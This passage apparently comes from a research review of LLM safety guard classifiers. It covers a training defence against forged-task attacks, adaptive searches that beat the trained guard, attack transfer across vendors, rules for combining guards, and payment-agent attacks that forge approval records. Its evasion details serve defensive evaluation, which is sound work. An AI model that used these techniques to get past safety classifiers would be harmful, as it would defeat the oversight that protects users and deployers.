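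Here c is the whole document and f is the original guard's score for a text on its own. If a harmful request scores 0.98 alone, the decoy scores 0.01 and the attacked document scores 0.02, the target is 0.98, so the new guard has to score the attacked document as high as the request alone. Including f(c) in the formula keeps the target high when each part looks harmless and only the combination is harmful, provided the original guard recognised the combination as harmful.

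During training, Kanwat knew where each part began and ended because a program had generated the attacks. The finished guard doesn't need that information, so it can judge a document in one pass. The training set had 5,000 harmful and harmless items. Each appeared once unchanged and twice with added text, usually an attack. The set also had 1,250 harmless texts with label-like structure, such as forms and chat logs, so that the guard wouldn't learn to flag labels themselves. A training run took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

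The following table compares this training with simpler defences on Shieldstral. The bypass rates come from attack families, decoys and questions that weren't in the training set.

| Defence | Bypass rate | Harmless structured text flagged | Harmless text plus harmless forged task flagged | Harmless text plus harmful forged task flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 100% |
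| Boundary tokens only | 76.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Flag anything with known labels | 23.2% | 58.6% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Split at known labels and score each part | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 100% |
| Training only (two runs) | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Training and boundary tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Training to match the original item only | 2.1% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Both methods that search for known labels used a list of English labels, and nearly all their failures came from labels in Spanish or Chinese. A longer list would catch those, but the attacker could choose labels that the new list doesn't contain.

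The bottom row shows why the target uses the most harmful part. Training the guard to give an attacked document the original item's score stops most rebinding. But the guard also learns to ignore whatever follows a forged label, so an attacker could put harmless text before the label and the harmful request after it. A guard trained this way caught only 0.8% of such texts, while the guard trained on the most harmful part caught all of them with the fixed decoys and at least 95.5% with new ones.

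Training on correct harmful and harmless labels, without the original guard's scores, left a similar gap. It reduced the bypass rate to about 1% and raised detection of ordinary harmful texts from 47% to about 84%. But the resulting guard caught only 8.0% to 8.6% of harmful texts placed after a forged label. It also flagged 12.6% to 14.9% of ordinary harmless texts, compared with about 5% for Kanwat's method.

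The original guard supplies the training targets in Kanwat's method, so the method isn't meant to improve ordinary detection. After training, Shieldstral still missed more than half of the harmful texts when there was no attack. Its accuracy on ordinary text changed little, but the samples were too small to rule out a loss larger than the limits Kanwat set in advance.

### An attacker who sees the trained guard's score

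Almost all the attacks in the training set, and all those used for the table, put the forged task after the request, but an adaptive attacker can put it elsewhere. Kanwat ran a search that could change the labels, position, decoy and forged question, and kept changes that lowered the trained guard's score. With at most 300 queries per item, the search got past the guard on 47 of 50 flagged items. In 34 of those cases, the best attack put the forged task before the request, a position that appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 altered training examples.

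Adding boundary tokens reduced the number of successful attacks to 34 of 50. This was the only test in which they clearly helped, and it compared a single training run of each version. GCG, which optimised a string inside the forged document, also succeeded against the guard trained without boundary tokens on all 20 items Kanwat tried.

A simpler search with the same budget added only harmless user prompts, with no labels or forged questions. It still succeeded against the trained guard on 26 of the 47 items where the full search had succeeded. Before training, the simpler search had succeeded on 35 of 50 items. So about half of the remaining successes may come from a general weakness to surrounding text, which training against forged tasks reduced but didn't remove.

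Access to scores seems to matter a great deal. Another search, which tried 684 prepared forms on each item without using scores to choose the next one, beat the trained guard on only four of 50. An attacker who sees only verdicts could run that search too. But the gap between 47 and four can't be attributed to scores alone, because the two searches also used different decoys. Every success of the score-guided search came from a set of 500 ordinary user prompts that the other search didn't have.

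### Carrying the defence to another guard

To test whether the defence works on guards other than Shieldstral, Kanwat applied the training, without boundary tokens, to the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The bypass rate for attack families left out of training fell from 82.0% to 2.5%, although these tests reused decoys and questions from the training set. On Qwen3Guard, the rate fell from 9.5% to zero, but this is weak evidence for the defence because most of the attacks used generic labels that rarely worked on that guard anyway.

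Training caused a larger increase in false alarms on Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard than on Shieldstral. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.4% of harmless texts that contained a forged task with a harmless decoy before training and 22.5% after. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Kanwat doesn't know why. On ordinary harmless texts, Llama Guard 3's false alarms fell slightly, from 16.9% to 15.0%, so the extra ones are concentrated in text that imitates a grading task. Few chat users would write such text by accident, but a company that uses a guard to screen security reports or documentation about AI systems could receive it regularly.

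Kanwat reported the attack to the vendors of all five guards in October 2026 and had received no response when the paper appeared. The code and a trained version of Shieldstral are public, so a developer can test the defence without waiting for a vendor.

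## What a second vendor's guard adds against an attacker who adapts

Suppose a deployer runs guards A and B from different vendors and blocks any message that either one flags. Suppose also that texts tuned on A have a transfer rate of only 3% on B. The protection from that low rate depends on what the attacker can do when a text fails.

### Three attackers facing the same two guards

An attacker who reuses finished texts gets one try per request. Low transfer protects directly against this attacker, because B still blocks 97% of the attacked requests it would have flagged without the attack. Optimised attacks often fail to transfer. The altered images that Shi and colleagues made for one guard rarely worked on another. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested 50 suffixes that had fooled a classifier built on DeBERTa, a small language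 model, and found that fooling this classifier was not enough to fool Llama Guard 3.

An attacker who can query the combined system can keep trying new texts. If each text that beats A has an independent 3% chance of beating B, 50 such texts give a 78% chance that at least one beats both. The real chance is probably lower, because B may recognise a particular request however the attacker words it. Low transfer mainly raises the number of queries the attacker needs, so it protects best when the deployer also limits queries. If the system reveals which guard blocked a message, the attacker can work on one guard at a time.

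An attacker who has both models can search for texts that fool both, for example by minimising the sum of the two guards' losses. Such texts may be easy to find even when the transfer rate between the guards is low.

*Online Shift Detection* includes a small test of a joint search, with full access to two classifiers from the same model family. Among prompts that both classifiers had flagged, optimising against both succeeded on 6 of 13, while optimising against one succeeded on 1 of 6. These samples are too small to establish that the joint search is better, but they show that it can work. Across all 20 prompts, the joint search failed on 9. Different tokenisers may be one reason, since a swap that helps against one classifier can change how the other splits the text. The paper doesn't include a joint search against Llama Guard 3.

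*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) attacked AI shopping agents rather than guards, altering product images to make the agents choose those products. A single image optimised against models from three vendors (Qwen, GLM and Kimi) worked on all three, though less well than images made for one model. Researchers have also shown that attacks on whole safeguard pipelines can transfer without access to the target.

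### Rules for combining verdicts

If either guard can block a message on its own, an attack has to get past both, but a false alarm from either one stops a harmless message. If the application blocks a message only when both guards flag it, false alarms become rare, but an attacker needs to fool only one guard. A majority vote among three guards falls between these two rules.

The table applies these rules to accuracies that Young measured for WildGuard, Granite Guardian 3.3 and Qwen3Guard 8B. It assumes that the guards' errors are independent.

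| Rule | Harmful prompts passed | Harmless prompts blocked | Guards an attack must fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard alone | 22.0% | 8.2% | That one |
| Granite Guardian alone | 22.9% | 12.0% | That one |
| Either of these two can block | 5.0% | 19.2% | Both |
| Both of these two must flag | 39.9% | 1.0% | Either one |
| Any of all three can block | 0.9% | 26.3% | All three |
| Two of all three must flag | 11.3% | 2.6% | Any two |

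Real guards make some of their errors on the same prompts. If the correlation between the first two guards' errors were 0.4 on both harmful and harmless prompts, the either-can-block rule would pass 12.0% of harmful prompts and block 15.6% of harmless ones. Overlap therefore reduces both the number of extra harmful prompts the second guard catches and the number of extra harmless prompts it blocks.

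A hypothetical attacker now tunes texts for 1,000 harmful prompts on WildGuard. If the bypass rate there is 90%, the transfer rate to Granite Guardian is 5%, and the guards' errors are again independent, WildGuard alone would pass about 922 of the prompts and Granite Guardian alone about 268. If a flag from either guard is enough to block a prompt, about 247 get through, so nearly all the protection comes from the guard that the attacker didn't tune on. If both guards must flag a prompt to block it, about 943 get through, so the low transfer rate gives almost no protection.

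An attacker who optimises against both guards might do much better against a rule that lets either guard block a prompt. At least one guard flags about 950 of the 1,000 prompts. If the attacker gets half of these past both guards, about 525 prompts get through in total, including the 50 or so that neither guard flags. The deployer still blocks 19.2% of harmless prompts, regardless of the attacker.

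Averaging the guards' scores has a different weakness. Suppose an attack cuts one guard's score from 0.98 to 0.02 while the other stays at 0.95. The average is 0.485, which is below a blocking threshold of 0.5, so the message gets through even though the second guard still rates it as very likely harmful. Using the higher of the two scores avoids this, but that is the same as the either-can-block rule.

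When either guard can block a request, adding a second guard helps an attacker who wants false alarms, because the attacker can target whichever guard is easier to fool. Shi and colleagues' images usually triggered a false alarm on the guard they were made for, but few transferred. Blocking a request only when both guards flag it would therefore prevent most of these images from getting requests blocked, but it would also make evasion easier.

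### An ensemble of guards from five vendors

*DualBreach* (2025) measured how well attacks transferred to guards from several vendors, then combined the guards. Its attack rewrites harmful requests in harmless-looking contexts and optimises the wording using Llama Guard 3. The table shows results for 100 AdvBench requests, with bypass rates given as ranges where the totals don't show exactly which requests passed.

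| Guard | Unaltered requests passed | Rewritten requests passed | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (source) | 1% | 97% | 97–98% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Guardrails AI | 2% | 92% | 92–94% |
| OpenAI moderation | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Google moderation | 30% | 45% | 21–64% |

The rewritten requests transferred almost completely to two guards that had caught most of the originals. The 100% figure for OpenAI is based on only six flagged items. The rewritten requests transferred much less to Google's service, which on two other sets of requests let through slightly fewer rewritten requests than unaltered ones.

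Little of this transfer came from tuning on Llama Guard 3. Rewriting requests without optimisation got 97% of them past Llama Guard 3, 99% past NeMo and 88% past Guardrails AI. The result therefore applies to readable framings rather than optimised strings. Rewriting may have made some requests harmless. Four chat models behind Llama Guard 3 gave answers graded as harmful to only 44% to 76% of the rewritten requests on a single try.

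The ensemble used decision trees to combine the five guards' verdicts. It caught every unaltered AdvBench request but passed 90% of the rewritten ones, compared with 97% for Llama Guard 3 alone. It passed 59% of persuasive prompts from an older attack, down from 66%. The ensemble helped more against GCG strings on another set, DNA, where it passed 9%, down from 36%. Those strings had been optimised to make a chat model comply, not to evade guards.

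The trees probably lost much of the benefit of diversity because of how they combined the guards' verdicts. Their training gave Llama Guard 3 full weight whenever it was right and used the other four guards only when it was wrong. Google's service alone blocked 55% of the rewritten AdvBench requests, so a rule that blocked a request whenever any guard flagged it would have passed at most 45% of them instead of 90%. That rule would probably also have caused more false alarms, which this comparison didn't measure.

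### What happens when layers are assembled

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether results for separate safeguards predict what gets through when the safeguards run together and any one of them can block. In their estimate, they counted a request as getting through only if attacks had beaten every safeguard on it separately. For six safeguards without the guard model, they estimated 47%, but attacks tuned on the combined safeguards succeeded on 57% of requests. The estimate was also 7 to 9 percentage points too low for all four pairs they tested.

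None of those pairs blocked more attacks than its stronger member alone. The six-safeguard stack did improve on its strongest member, which let through 65% of attacks. Adding the guard model to the stack cut the share let through to about 2%. The guard alone let through 3%, and too few attacks succeeded to tell whether the other six layers helped.

The estimate for false refusals was also too low. On 100 harmless prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal on 60 when tested separately, so Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a rate of 0.60. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change how the chat model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

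Two guard models that only read the same message and return verdicts don't interact like this. A deployer can work out their combined false alarms exactly from each guard's verdicts on the same harmless prompts. How often attacks succeed is harder to predict, because an adaptive attacker writes new texts against the combined system.

The guard model's strength depended heavily on the attacker. The genetic search, which combined ready-made framing sentences, got a harmful answer on 3% of attempts with the guard in place. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its prompts after reading the replies, succeeded on 19%, even though it typically tried only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard recognised the framing sentences as jailbreaks but judged many of the rewritten requests to be harmless.

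The second attacker succeeded on 22% of attempts without any safeguard, so the guard barely reduced its success. The same guard had cut the genetic search's success from 74% to 3%. A deployer who tested only the genetic search might conclude that a second guard was unnecessary. However, the stack had only one guard model, so we can't tell whether another vendor's guard would have caught the rewritten requests.

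### Does a different vendor mean different mistakes?

A second vendor's guard may differ in its training data, policy, tokeniser and update schedule. An attacker then has more to learn and may have to repeat the work after each update. The Google results in *DualBreach* show that the benefit can be large when one vendor's guard resists an attack that defeats the others.

Yang's results for agent-safety judges also offer some support. If "review" counts as a miss, three Claude judges all missed the same 32 of the 560 actions they should have blocked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 13 of those 32. Adding the third Claude judge to a panel of GPT-5.5 and the other two caught at most 6 of the 19 to 25 actions the panel had missed. But pairs with a DeepSeek judge showed no such advantage, and the records for GPT-5.5 are incomplete.

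Yang's fixed pattern-matching rules, a different kind of check, helped more, catching 28 of the 32 actions that all three Claude judges missed. A check's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it would add. Extra rules cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that the original rules and a panel of three judges had both missed, whichever panel was used.

Other studies of language models also suggest that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that two models fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that replacing one of two identical models with a different model made their failures less correlated in all six comparisons. Choosing the replacement from another vendor rather than the same one had no additional effect that replicated. The test used only one replacement from the same vendor and one from another, too few to settle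 the question for vendors in general.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor than the vendor. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much two models' answers have in common when a program compresses them:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

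C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two answers, and C(xy) is their size when the program compresses them together. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that reflects only character frequency. On ten separate benchmarks, models that were further apart by this measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers. Their chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the closest pairs and 0.086 among the most distant, so even the most distant pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. Differences in the meaning of the answers had little effect, with averages of 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant. These were general-purpose models answering ordinary questions, so the measure still needs testing on guards under attack.

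Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a reason for such overlap. The paper concerns AI systems that write, defend and test software, but the argument also applies to guards. Two vendors may train on the same public data, start from the same base model or use similar tools. Ghanem therefore treats independence as something to measure for each pair. The proposed measure compares how often two systems fail together with how often they would if they were independent. For two guards, it becomes:

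R = P(both miss) / (p1·p2)

An R of 1 means the misses are independent, and a higher R means they overlap more than chance would predict. The two Claude judges each missed 10.5% of actions and both missed the same 5.2%, so their R is about 4.7.

### Fourteen models facing the same payment attacks

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) shows how low transfer and a shared weakness can occur together in payment agents. Uchibeke collected attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI agent send money to recipients its policy didn't allow, then replayed them on 14 models from eight labs. Of the 2,809 attacks at the three policy levels that allowed payments only to approved recipients, ten succeeded when Uchibeke replayed only the attacker's final message, each on exactly one model.

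With the attacker's full sequence of messages, 73 attacks succeeded on at least one model. Of those, 40 succeeded on two or more, and none succeeded on more than five. Those 40 were only 1.4% of all the attacks, but over half of the attacks that succeeded on any model. The second figure is the better guide to whether a successful attack transfers, because the first includes thousands of attacks that never worked.

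In most of the successes with full conversations, the attacker forged a record showing that the recipient had already passed a check. This technique worked on seven models from five labs. Uchibeke concludes that switching models would probably stop a known attack but wouldn't give general protection. The contestants hadn't adapted their attacks to each of the 14 models, so the results apply to an attacker who reuses texts.

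Forbidden payments went through in 140 of 76,842 test runs without a fixed check on the recipient, and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Uchibeke works for APort, the company behind the check. The check worked because it compared the actual recipient with an approved list and ignored the conversation. A content guard can't usually rely on such a simple rule, but a deployer whose agent can take only a few dangerous actions may gain more from this kind of check than from a second guard.

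### Testing a pair of guards

A deployer can find out what a second guard adds with a test like this:

1. **Fix the setup.** Record both guards' versions, policies and thresholds, and decide whether a middle label such as "controversial" counts as a block.
2. **Send both guards the same unaltered harmful prompts.** Save both verdicts for every prompt. These give each guard's miss rate, the joint miss rate and R. Calculate each guard's bypass rate only over its own flagged items, and the pair's only over prompts that at least one guard flagged.
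3. **Test reused attacks in both directions.** Tune attacks on A and send the finished texts to B, then do the reverse. This measures protection against an attacker who can't adapt.
4. **Adapt the attacks.** Tune them on each guard separately and then on the pair as deployed, with the same number of tries per request. Use at least two kinds of attack, including a language model that rewrites requests, and check that the chat model still gives harmful answers to the texts that pass.
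5. **Count false alarms on ordinary traffic.** Include role-play, security questions and other harmless text that resembles attacks, and record how many messages only the second guard blocks.
6. **Compare the pair with a stricter single guard.** Lower A's threshold until it causes as many false alarms as the pair, then attack it in the same way. If A alone now stops as many attacks, the second guard adds cost without adding protection.

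Showing that a rate is low takes many independent requests. If none of n independent requests gets through, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Uchibeke applied this rule to the 790 sessions the attacks came from, not the 69,297 runs, because attacks from the same session resemble each other, and got an upper limit of 0.38%. A deployer who tries 20 versions of each of 300 requests similarly has 300 independent requests, not 6,000. If no version gets past both guards, the upper limit is about 1%, and it applies only to the kinds of attack tested.
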